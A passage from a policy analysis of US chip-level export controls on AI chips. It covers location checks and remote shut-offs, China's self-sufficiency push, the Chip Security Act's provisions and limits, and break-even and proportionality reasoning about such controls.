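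Unit counts overstate the strength of the Chinese chips, because many are much less capable. Analysts consider Huawei's best commercial series, the Ascend 950, roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Tang and Tran say the H200 is generally thought to keep an advantage over Huawei's chips in software, in connecting large clusters and in work done per watt. Since the H200, Nvidia has released the more capable Blackwell generation and begun shipping the next one, Vera Rubin.

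China also can't yet make enough good chips. Estimated H200 sales, at just under 1 million, were more than twice the number of comparable chips that Tang and Tran expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Demand in China still exceeds supply, which is why the price of an H200 server could triple. Some chips sold as Chinese were also made outside China. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, so the existence of a Huawei chip doesn't prove that Chinese factories could have made it alone.

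### What Nvidia has lost

Huang complains that American policy has forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. If he means $50 billion a year, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about six weeks. The company forecasts $130 billion in total revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

Nvidia may also win some of the business back with weaker products. The RTX Pro cards that the three Chinese companies ordered would bring in over half of Huang's $50 billion at list prices if Nvidia delivers them all. Those orders could still fall through, since Beijing has shown with the H200 that it can stop an import after the buyer and Washington have agreed.

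None of these losses measures the cost of chip-level controls. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese market share because of sales bans that began in 2022 and, more recently, Beijing's import limits. Over that period, no law required AI chips to report their location or to stop working without a licence. Nvidia may have lost some orders because of the H20 dispute, but Beijing was already steering companies towards Chinese suppliers, and the sales figures don't separate the two effects.

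### What China would have done anyway

China began its push for self-sufficiency well before anyone proposed a location check for AI chips. ABC News dates the push to 2019, when Washington first cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Vipra argues that the bans of 2022 gave China a further reason to build its own industry. CSIS says that Beijing has used American controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

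The bans are probably not China's only reason for building its own chip industry, since it didn't slow down when Washington began to lift them. Tang and Tran find that the H200 decision doesn't appear to have changed China's long-standing effort to replace American technology, and they suggest that Beijing is using the imports as a stopgap while its own factories catch up.

The H200 sales aren't a clean test because they came with a tariff and many conditions, and after seven years of restrictions Beijing had good reason to think the offer might not last. China might have developed its own chips more slowly if Washington had never restricted Huawei. But nobody can undo that now, so the question is how much a new control would add to China's push.

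A location check would probably add little to distrust abroad. CSIS predicts that Beijing will present even limited tracking as proof of American overreach. It probably will, but Beijing already says much the same about ordinary export licences. An operating licence could do more damage, because it would confirm the suspicion Beijing voiced about the H20 and threaten chips that Chinese companies had bought legally. Those companies have been the main Chinese advocates of buying American chips, so an operating licence would weaken the people in China who have most resisted delinking.

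The larger effect could be on countries that haven't started building their own chip industries. China's experience suggests that once a government has invested in its own industry, lifting the restriction doesn't bring it back as a customer. Few other countries could afford to copy China, but some could decide to buy Chinese chips.

### Using location checks to allow more exports

Location checks could also slow the shift away from American chips abroad, if they led Washington to allow more exports. CSIS, which is sceptical of mandatory checks, recommends voluntary ones that would give trusted companies easier access to American technology.

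For example, suppose BIS is holding up 300,000 chips a year for data centres in Malaysia because it can't tell honest buyers from front companies. If location checks persuaded BIS to release two-thirds of them, buyers would get 200,000 more chips a year, worth $6 billion at $30,000 each, and would have less reason to consider Huawei. CSIS estimates that the landmark servers needed for these checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If smugglers diverted 2% of the extra chips, that would be 4,000 a year, compared with the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates reached China illegally over 2024 and 2025.

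The argument is much weaker for sales to China itself. If a company in Beijing has a licence for its chips, confirming their location doesn't show whether the army is renting them. Tang and Tran likewise consider the H200 conditions hard to audit, because a shell company can hide the real user and Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work.

Honest buyers also have little reason to expect Washington to reward them for accepting location checks. It approved H200 sales to China without requiring such checks, and it imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries even though Nvidia already had software that could indicate which country certain chips were in. A proposal that promises more exports in return for location checks should therefore write the licence exemption into the rule. Otherwise buyers may face both the checks and the licences.

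### How delinking would weaken the controls

A chip that China designs and makes itself will not respond to an American ping, so as such chips multiply, even perfect enforcement addresses a smaller part of the danger. Smuggled chips now provide about a third of China's AI compute, so halving smuggling would slow Chinese research by about a month a year. If China's other sources of compute doubled while smuggling stayed the same, smuggled chips would provide only a fifth, and halving smuggling would slow research by less than three weeks a year.

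Other buyers, not only smugglers' customers, could switch to Chinese chips. Once China makes more good chips than it needs, it can export them without American controls, and a project that wants to avoid scrutiny can easily buy those instead. Such a surplus doesn't look imminent while Chinese companies are short of chips.

Washington would lose bargaining power as well. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which China still needs American chips, and the controls get their force from that need. The threat to withhold H200s matters to Alibaba only while Huawei can't supply an equally good chip.

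Once the controls stopped working against China, American allies and law-abiding companies would still have them in their data centres, along with the risks of misuse and sabotage. The most worrying case, a secret project to train a very powerful model, could then run entirely on chips that had never been registered with an American server. Only an agreement with Beijing could bring those chips under any control, and Beijing would be less likely to sign one if it had come to see controls in chips as an American weapon over the previous decade.

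## The Chip Security Act and the limits written into it

A location check avoids most of the dangers of remote shut-off, as long as it isn't expanded to do more than check location. The Chip Security Act, the main US bill to require such checks, contains several clauses meant to keep its requirements narrow, so it is a good test of how much protection written limits can give.

### From a separate bill to the defence bill

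Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists cosponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

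Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so legislators attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. The latest one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains acts on forests and water projects. Attached measures can still be removed. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Nvidia led lobbying in 2025, with White House backing, to strip a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill.

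This time the chip measures had more support. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them in early December, which allowed negotiators to include them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long and would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

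As of 9 December the Act was not yet law, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days. The House passed an earlier version of the bill on 22 July.

### Which chips the Act covers and which methods count

Huizenga's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the whole scheme. The final law may differ. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the negotiators had softened another chip measure, the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

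The June text covers AI chips that are already subject to export controls, and the computers that contain them, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. The duty to secure a chip falls on its designer, not on a factory that only makes it, so Nvidia would be covered but TSMC would not.

The duty begins when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. Chips already in foreign data centres are not covered until someone sells or transfers them, and the Act does not directly address the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

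Four kinds of "chip security mechanism" would count:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification;
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

The Secretary can choose different methods for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might therefore only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor's chips had to answer pings. This makes some sense, because the American company must show that it keeps continuous control of its chips and is easier to punish if it lies. But both companies would have a stake in the Secretary's choice, and the June text puts few limits on it.

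Two of the four methods add nothing to the chip, so the Act could end up relying mostly on audits and paperwork, with chip-level controls in only a few places.

### Deadlines and reports

The timetable runs from the day the president signs the law. If that were 20 December 2026, the Commerce Secretary would have to meet these deadlines:

1. By 18 July 2027, send Congress a report that recommends mechanisms, based on their costs and feasibility.
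2. By 16 September 2027, publish proposed rules.
3. By 20 December 2027, issue the final rule and start requiring the mechanisms.
4. By 20 December 2028, and once a year for three more years, report on whether to strengthen them.

The June text says only that the final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted to a "destination of concern", after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. This duty would include reporting evidence of tampering. The wording of what triggers a report would matter a great deal to honest customers, because a slow network can also prevent a ping from confirming a chip's location.

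BIS could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and demand the necessary information from almost anyone in the supply chain. Location checks need such a record to be useful. It would also be the most sensitive data in the scheme, and the June text doesn't say how long BIS may keep it or which other agencies may see it.

Breaching the Chip Security Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful offences.

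### How the Act could expand

"Destination of concern" covers every country under a US arms embargo, including China, and "any other country determined by the Secretary". The June text sets no criteria for adding a country, so the controls could expand beyond their original purpose.

The yearly reviews are the other route to preventive controls. In each one, the Secretary must study how to stop people from tampering with chips, and may also study any other method for "the prevention of unauthorized use". An operating licence would qualify because it prevents unauthorised use. The review must cover each method's cost, its effect on the chip's performance, any security flaws it might introduce and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it. The Secretary may then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of completing the review. On the timetable above, the last review would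 come in December 2031, so the power to add mechanisms would lapse around the end of 2033, but the mechanisms themselves would have no end date.

The main protection against a remote shut-off is a rule for interpreting the law. It states that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. A companion clause applies the same rule to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

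Under the clause, the law doesn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch. Supporters take this to rule out a mandatory kill switch, but the clause doesn't expressly forbid the Secretary to require one. A Secretary who wanted kill switches could argue that the power to require "enhanced" mechanisms is a permission, which the clause doesn't affect. A company could reply that Congress would hardly have mentioned kill switches if it meant to allow them. The company may have the better argument, but if the bill is meant to forbid mandatory kill switches, the words "the Secretary may not require" would have avoided the dispute.

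Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor The Business Times reports whether the clause survived the final negotiations. Anyone relying on the clause to judge the Act would need to check the enacted wording, including whether "direct" has become "authorise" or "permit".

### What changed between versions

The requirement to build a mechanism into the chip has weakened. The August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export, and required the Secretary to impose a notification duty on export licence holders. By March 2026, the mechanism only had to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had been diverted, and on-site audits met that requirement.

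The March text applied this requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text replaced those words with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress. This is a large concession, because the Secretary writes the recommendations. If the Secretary recommended company statements for nearly everyone, the law would probably require little else.

Rehman adds that the original bill of May 2025 had shorter deadlines, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them, which is a plausible guess. The changes make the Act harder to abuse, since an audit can't turn into a kill switch. They may also make it less effective, because in CSET's simulations pings found more diverted chips per dollar than inspections did.

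### Supporters and opponents

When the sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, they argued that smuggling is widespread and that the technology to detect it already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association disputes that the technology is ready.

The bill partly addresses the association's complaint, because its initial requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. Audits are certainly feasible. The complaint makes more sense as a warning about large-scale pings, since no regulator has run them across millions of chips.

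Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him that chip-tracking mandates were feasible, which also weakens the complaint. He said the company put nothing in writing, and it did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). As a cosponsor, Foster has a reason to report the conversation favourably, but Nvidia later decided to require its own tool for foreign neoclouds, which makes his account easier to believe. Nvidia has been more guarded in public, and the same article notes that it would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

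Nvidia could also believe that ping-based location checks are easy to build and still oppose a government mandate for them, if it expects the mandate to lose it foreign customers.

Start-ups that sell location verification, such as Lucid Computing, would profit from the Act because it would bring them customers who are legally required to have the technology. Their assurances that it is ready therefore warrant as much skepticism as chip makers' warnings that it isn't.

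Rehman thinks the bill is too weak because its inspections would be predictable and are only one of several options, and because some deadlines are longer than Rehman expects AI to take to become extremely powerful. But the deadlines are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. It would be reasonable to press for earlier audits and company statements, which need no new technology. For pings, a few months of testing on real networks would be worth the wait, because a badly set threshold could flag many honest customers.

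The Act's modest start would not reassure a critic like Vipra, who objects to what a government could do once the system is in place. The clauses on new countries and enhanced mechanisms give her objection some support.

### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails for governing compute. The table applies them to the June text.

| Guardrail | What the June text does | Met? |
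|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | It covers only data-centre chips sent or moved abroad. It has no minimum quantity, so a foreign university with eight chips is included. | Mostly |
| Protect privacy | The Secretary must give priority to confidentiality when adding mechanisms, and must explain how the rules fit local privacy laws. The register has no limit on how long BIS keeps data. | Partly |
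| Use compute controls only where prevention is justified | It aims at diversion to embargoed countries, but the Secretary can add other countries without showing any particular danger. | Partly |
| Review regularly which technologies to control | The Secretary must keep the list of covered chips up to date and assess foreign competition every year. The scheduled reviews are mainly about strengthening the mechanisms. | Mostly |
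| Add substantive and procedural safeguards | It requires public consultation and notice to Congress before a waiver. The kill-switch clause is weak, and ordinary court review is missing. | Largely not |

The failure on safeguards is the most serious because safeguards would keep the other four in place. The safeguards Sastry and colleagues have in mind include limits on what regulators can demand, public comment on new rules, and a chance to go to court. The June text repeatedly orders the Secretary to consult the public. But it also applies the Export Control Reform Act's administrative procedures, which exempt export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies normally use that law to challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary.

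One safeguard deals with the growth of rival chip industries. The Secretary may waive any of the requirements, but only if they unduly burden American competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and other export powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips that escape the rules. Congress must get 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis. The government could use this waiver if Chinese chips without location checks became common, but it wouldn't have to, and a customer can't ask a court to require a waiver.

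The June text also does not guarantee buyers anything in return for accepting the checks. The Secretary's reports must include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips that have the mechanisms, but nobody has to act on the recommendations.

### Which limits would last

Even if Congress rewrote the clause as a plain ban on kill switches, a later Congress could repeal it like any other ordinary law. Each year's defence bill would offer a chance to do so, and few members will notice one altered sentence among 4,000 pages.

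Repealing a ban on kill switches would still be harder than it sounds in normal times. The Act took 19 months to reach the final defence bill despite a unanimous committee vote, and a bill to permit kill switches would face opposition from chip makers and their customers. The ban would be more at risk in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it might repeal a ban on kill switches as quickly after a major AI-assisted attack.

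The June text does not change the government's other export powers, so BIS might try to get round the limit by making a shut-off mechanism a condition of an ordinary export licence. Only a ban that also covered those powers would prevent this.

#### Expiry dates

A control with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing, so its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas a control without one stays in force until its opponents win a majority to end it.

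Expiry dates mostly failed to end the powers in the Patriot Act, although they did force Congress to revisit the most disputed ones. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, one of which was the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, until they lapsed in 2020.

The same defence bill would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. But the June text of the Chip Security Act sets no end date for the tracking requirement. A five-year limit would be sensible because it would allow time to collect evidence from real use. Before Congress renewed the requirement, the Commerce Department should have to show how many diverted chips the checks had found.

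#### Independent audit

The audits in the June text cover only chip owners. Nobody independent would audit the government or the company that runs the landmark servers. That audit matters for function creep because an auditor could check which countries were on the forbidden list, who had looked at the register, and whether any software update had given the location tool the ability to slow a chip.

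Such an audit costs little compared with the system it monitors, and it can catch changes too small to attract Congress's attention. But it finds misuse only after it has happened. The auditor also needs to be free to publish, which may be difficult because export-control law keeps much of the information companies supply confidential.

#### Court review

Unlike an auditor, a court can order an agency to stop. Court review would be most useful to a company that lost access to chips because of a failed location check but could show that the chips had never moved. A bill could restore ordinary court review for decisions based on these checks, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days so that the company would not go bankrupt while it waited.

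Courts are less useful against gradual expansion. A judge can enforce only the limits in the law, and the clause on kill switches is too loose to give a judge much to enforce. Companies that depend on the agency for their next licence may also be afraid to sue, as Nvidia's acceptance of revenue sharing suggests.

#### Chips that cannot be disabled

The other protections depend on officials obeying the law. A chip that can't be stopped on command protects its owner even if officials break the law or a thief steals the maker's keys. A later Congress could order a different design, but that would affect only chips made afterwards.

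The length of this delay depends on how fast the market is growing. If chips last five years and sales are steady, only a fifth of the chips in use would have the new switch after one year. If sales double every year, just over half would. Owners of older chips would still have working machines, and the public would have some time to object.

The June text makes this kind of protection hard to achieve. It does not direct the Secretary to mandate hardware changes, so the early location checks will probably run in software. Software checks are cheap and quick to introduce, but the maker can also change them remotely. The maker could later update a tool that only reads a chip's identity so that it prevents the chip from starting, if the chip's built-in software accepts the update.

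A rule could close much of this gap by requiring the owner's approval, as well as the maker's signature, for any update that affects whether a chip runs. Owners could then refuse new restrictions, but they could also refuse genuine security fixes, and a smuggler would certainly refuse an update that made diversion easier to detect. That drawback is acceptable for a location check, since investigators would have reason to look into a diverted chip once it stopped responding to pings. But the rule would defeat the purpose of an operating licence, which is designed to work without the owner's consent.

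## Weighing a possible catastrophe against more certain costs

Even a control with firm legal limits costs money from the day it takes effect, while the catastrophe it targets may never happen, and nobody knows how likely it is. US agencies have the same difficulty when they write rules against terrorism, and often handle it by working backwards from the cost.

### Break-even analysis

Suppose a town can pay $1 million a year for a barrier that would halve the chance of a $100 million flood. The barrier pays for itself if the yearly chance of a flood without it is above 2%, because half of 2% of $100 million is $1 million. The town still doesn't know that chance, but it only has to judge whether it is above 2%. This is called break-even analysis, and the 2% is the break-even probability.

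The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to use the method when they can't put figures on important benefits or costs. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for many of its rules on terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). For a rule on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs, the department calculated how often an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have to happen for the rule's benefits to offset its cost. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a 2007 working paper, took the same approach to a rule on border documents because the data on benefits were inadequate.

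In a more recent example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed cybersecurity rules for railways and pipelines in November 2024. The rules would cost freight railways $98 million a year, so they would break even if they prevented one $10 billion incident about every 102 years. The industry estimates that a complete shutdown of US freight rail would cost more than $2 billion a day, so a five-day shutdown would exceed that amount. But the break-even figure counts only the attacks that the rules stop. If they stopped one attack in ten, such attacks would have to occur about every ten years for the rules to break even. TSA didn't estimate what share of attacks the rules would stop. It left the benefits unquantified and concluded that they were likely to justify the costs, which the break-even arithmetic alone can't show.

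BIS, which would write any rule on chips, put the cost of its January 2025 rule on internet-connected vehicles at $160 million to $250 million a year. A summary of the rule by GAO, Congress's auditing office, lists benefits including "reduced chances of catastrophic attack" but does not quantify them.

### Two invented cases

A chip-level control needs a longer formula than a flood barrier, because the control might cause a disaster itself. It passes if

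p × r × L > C + q × M

where

- p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe without the control;
- r is the share of that chance that the control removes;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- C is the yearly cost of the control;
- q is the yearly chance that the control itself causes a disaster, for example through sabotage;
- M is the loss from that disaster.

All the numbers in the next two cases are invented. In both, L is $1 trillion.

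The first control is a location check that costs $200 million a year and removes 1% of the risk. It can't stop a chip, so q × M is set at zero. Its expected benefit is p × 1% × $1 trillion, or p × $10 billion. This exceeds the $200 million cost if p is above 2% a year, which is equivalent to one such catastrophe every 50 years on average.

The second is a remote shut-off that costs $20 billion a year, including lost business, and removes 10% of the risk. It also creates a 0.5% yearly chance of sabotage costing $500 billion, which brings the total expected cost to $22.5 billion a year. The benefit is p × $100 billion, so the shut-off is worthwhile only if p is above 22.5%. That would mean a 72% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe within five years, and anyone who believed the danger was that high would want to remove far more than a tenth of it.

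The published estimates for running ping servers are far below $200 million, so the figure in the first case leaves plenty of money for inspections and customers' time. If the true cost were $10 million, the break-even probability would be 0.1%. The size of the loss matters just as much. With the original costs and an L of $10 trillion, the break-even probabilities would fall to 0.2% for the location check and 2.25% for the shut-off.

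Breaking even shows only that a control is better than nothing, and another control may be better still. At p = 23%, the shut-off has a net benefit of $0.5 billion a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the location check. Replacing the location check with the shut-off would cost an extra $22.3 billion and remove an extra 9% of the risk, which is worthwhile only if p is nearly 25% or higher.

### The share of the risk that a control removes

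The result is very sensitive to r, which is hard to estimate. The table shows the break-even value of p for different values of r, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Location check | Remote shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 1% | 2% | None: fails even at 100% |
| 0.1% | 20% | None: fails even at 100% |
| Zero or negative | None | None |

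A control with an r of zero has no benefit, however likely the catastrophe is. If r is negative, the control adds to the danger, and a higher p weakens the case for it. For example, at p = 5%, a location check with an r of −1% would cost $200 million a year and add $500 million a year in expected losses. Stressing the size of the danger therefore doesn't answer someone who doubts that a control works.

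The value of r could be negative if a control drives secret projects onto chips that outsiders can't monitor, or makes a rival refuse an agreement that would have reduced the risk. This is a more realistic worry for a shut-off than for a location check.

The 1% for the location check could come from a chain of guesses. Suppose that 10% of the risk comes from projects that depend on smuggled chips, that the check stops a fifth of the smuggling, and that buyers replace half of the missing chips. If the risk falls in proportion to the number of chips, r is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. The share of smuggling stopped is especially uncertain, since Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of deterrence is unknowable. Assuming a proportional fall in risk is also generous to the check, because a project with fewer chips may finish later rather than fail.

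Smugglers and attackers will also adapt. The National Academies warn that terrorists who can't get the chemicals for a bomb may use a vehicle or a knife instead, or go somewhere else. A location check's r might be high in the first year, then fall as smugglers learn to get around the check.

It's also easy to mistakenly combine p, the probability of one danger, with r, the share of risk removed, for another. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%, with engineered pandemics accounting for 2% and secret training projects abroad for 1%. A location check does almost nothing about pandemics, so only the 1% is relevant. If the check removes a hundredth of that 1% risk, its expected benefit is $100 million a year, half its cost, even though the 3% total is above the break-even probability.

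### Liberties and costs to people abroad

The formula has no term for liberty. A company that needs a regulator's permission to keep its machines running has lost some freedom even if the regulator always says yes, but C includes only what the company spends on the paperwork.

Agencies can extend break-even analysis to such costs, since OMB's guidance also calls for them to ask how large the unquantified costs would have to be to cancel the net benefit. At p = 5%, the location check has an expected benefit of $500 million and a cost of $200 million, so the lost liberty would have to be worth more than $300 million a year to change the answer. Some people will reject that question because they think a government may not trade other people's rights for safety, however great the benefit. A government could instead set limits first, such as a ban on shutting down a machine without a court order,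 and compare only the controls that stay within them.

The formula also adds up gains and losses without showing who they fall on, and American calculations may leave out foreigners altogether. OMB's 2003 guidance directs agencies to focus on effects within the United States and report effects abroad separately. CPAC, a conservative campaign group, complained that the 2023 version that replaced it counted global benefits for rules with domestic costs. The White House (2025) then ordered a return to the 2003 text, which OMB reinstated in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

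Controls on exported chips create the opposite problem, because foreign buyers would bear much of the cost of preventing a catastrophe that might hit Americans. Suppose people abroad bear $15 billion of the shut-off's $20 billion yearly cost. If officials count the whole world's loss in L but only the American share of C, the break-even probability drops from 22.5% to 7.5%. Officials can defend counting only Americans or counting everyone, as long as they do the same for both L and C.

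Vipra adds an objection that is hard to express in dollars. She writes that researchers who favour these controls don't discuss what it would mean for one government to decide what advanced AI training the whole world can do, and that not everyone wants the United States to dominate the field. Even if the controls make Brazil safer, a buyer there can't vote for the officials who would operate them.

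### What happened with security spending after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied break-even analysis to the extra money that US governments spent on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This extra spending had reached $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk, an estimate they considered generous.

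On those assumptions, the spending would break even if there were 1,667 attacks a year costing $100 million each, or more than four a day. If the attacks were on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, breaking even would take more than 30 a year. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the government wasted a great deal of money.

Part of Mueller and Stewart's calculation supports the case for chip controls, however. A nuclear explosion in Manhattan could cost $5 trillion, and the spending would break even at a rate of one such attack every 30 years. When the loss is that large, a fairly small probability can justify a large budget, even by a sceptic's figures. Mueller and Stewart reply that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, not on protection in general. By the same reasoning, someone who fears an engineered pandemic should probably pay for screening DNA orders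 before paying for controls in chips.

Mueller and Stewart also found that the Department of Homeland Security often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A very important target could therefore rank high even if nobody was going to attack it. They call this mistake "probability neglect", a term they credit to the law professor Cass Sunstein. An argument for chip controls that describes ever larger disasters without estimating p or r has the same flaw.

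The reassuring conclusions about terrorism don't carry over to AI, because they could be based on decades of attack records. Insurers also price terrorism risk. In 2009 a typical terrorism policy on a $303 million property cost $9,541 a year, which implied a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and insurers don't sell cover for trillion-dollar losses, so estimates of the probability p will remain much rougher.

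### Precaution for and against a control

When nobody can estimate p, people often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its strong form requires a government to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it's likely to do significant harm. Applied to AI, it could require putting a shut-off in every chip before anyone has proved the danger. But it also forbids the shut-off, because a saboteur might use it to disable hospitals and banks, and nobody can prove that this won't happen.

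Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle as "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Mueller and Stewart make a similar point by quoting the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who writes that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite."

Sunstein doesn't oppose precaution against disasters, though. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that spending money to avoid a small chance of complete disaster can make sense, and gives terrorism as an example. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, goes further and defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds:

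- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay unjustifiably when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.
- Under "uncertainty", unlike ordinary "risk", nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

The first two are good reasons to take p × L seriously, and both plausibly apply to AI. The third is harder to use. Maximin, a common rule for decisions under uncertainty, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without the shut-off, the worst outcome is a $1 trillion catastrophe. The shut-off removes only 10% of the risk, so the worst outcome with it is the same catastrophe plus the cost of the control and possibly the sabotage. Maximin therefore favours a control only if the control makes the worst outcome impossible or less severe, and no proposed chip-level control comes close to making an AI catastrophe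 impossible.

Sunstein (2006) offers a more useful idea for chips in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He suggests that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government could pay to design and test a shut-off without putting one in any chip sold.

Suppose the design work costs $300 million a year for five years, or $1.5 billion, and there is a 10% chance that new evidence will put p at 40%. At that level, the shut-off's net benefit would be $17.5 billion a year. If the design work allowed the government to introduce the shut-off two years earlier, the gain would be $35 billion. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $3.5 billion, more than twice what the design work costs. However, most chips in use would still be old ones when the emergency came.

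Installing an unused shut-off in every new chip would solve that problem and might also be called an option. But the q × M term would apply from the first sale, because a thief could steal the keys even if the government had never used the switch.

### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, the European Union and many other places use a proportionality test when a government restricts a right for a legitimate purpose. They usually ask whether the measure is suitable, meaning it helps achieve the purpose; whether it is necessary, meaning no milder measure would work as well; and whether it is balanced, meaning the gain is worth the burden on the people affected.

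The suitability question largely overlaps with r, and a control with an r of zero fails at once. The necessity question compares the control with milder alternatives, which a simple break-even calculation leaves out. The last question lets a judge consider liberties without putting a price on them, but two judges may weigh them differently, and neither can prove the other wrong.

A location check should pass the suitability test if it catches a reasonable number of smugglers. Its necessity depends on whether audits or more BIS staff would catch as many. It has a good chance of passing the balance test, as long as a failed ping leads to an investigation rather than directly to punishment.

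Whether a shut-off switch passes these tests depends on its target. It would fail the necessity test against an American company, because a court order can stop the company's machines. If the target is a secret project abroad, there may be no milder measure that works as well, since a location check can't shut the machines down. The main difficulty in that case is balance, because every honest customer would have to accept the switch so that a government could use it against a few dishonest ones.

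### Whether national security deserves priority

Supporters of chip controls sometimes give a threat to national security more weight than an equally large threat of another kind. They have some good reasons, since the harm may be vast or irreversible and the people behind it may be beyond the reach of any court. But the size and permanence of the harm are already in the formula if L includes the full loss. Although the courts' lack of reach explains why penalties would fail, it doesn't make the loss any bigger. Adding extra weight because a threat is labeled "national security" would count the same features twice.

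According to an older argument, security comes first because people can't enjoy their other freedoms under invasion or anarchy. That is persuasive for threats to a country's survival, but governments use the term "security" much more widely. Mueller and Stewart report that by 2008, US spending on homeland security exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion. Yet after the 2001 attacks, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, fewer than the 320 a year who drowned in bathtubs in the United States.

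Even someone who puts security first has to count the security costs of a shut-off, including sabotage and faster delinking. Officials can therefore best answer Vipra's complaint that the fears are vague by specifying which attacker they fear, which chips the attacker would use, and how much less likely a shut-off would make the attack. If they can't do this in public, someone independent needs to check what they say in private.

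### How far courts defer

American judges usually defer to the government on national security. A federal appeals court did so in 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, a case about emergency orders on railway cybersecurity. The TSA had issued the first order in October 2022 and a revised one each year since, each without the usual public consultation. The railways argued that a threat lasting for years couldn't be an emergency.

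The court disagreed. It noted that six declared national emergencies had lasted more than 25 years, and that the law gave TSA wide discretion. It also gave practical reasons for deference, including the government's access to intelligence, its ability to react quickly and TSA's expertise in transport security. The judges acknowledged a Supreme Court warning that national security must not become a "talisman" for warding off inconvenient claims, but they saw no reason to distrust the intelligence reports.

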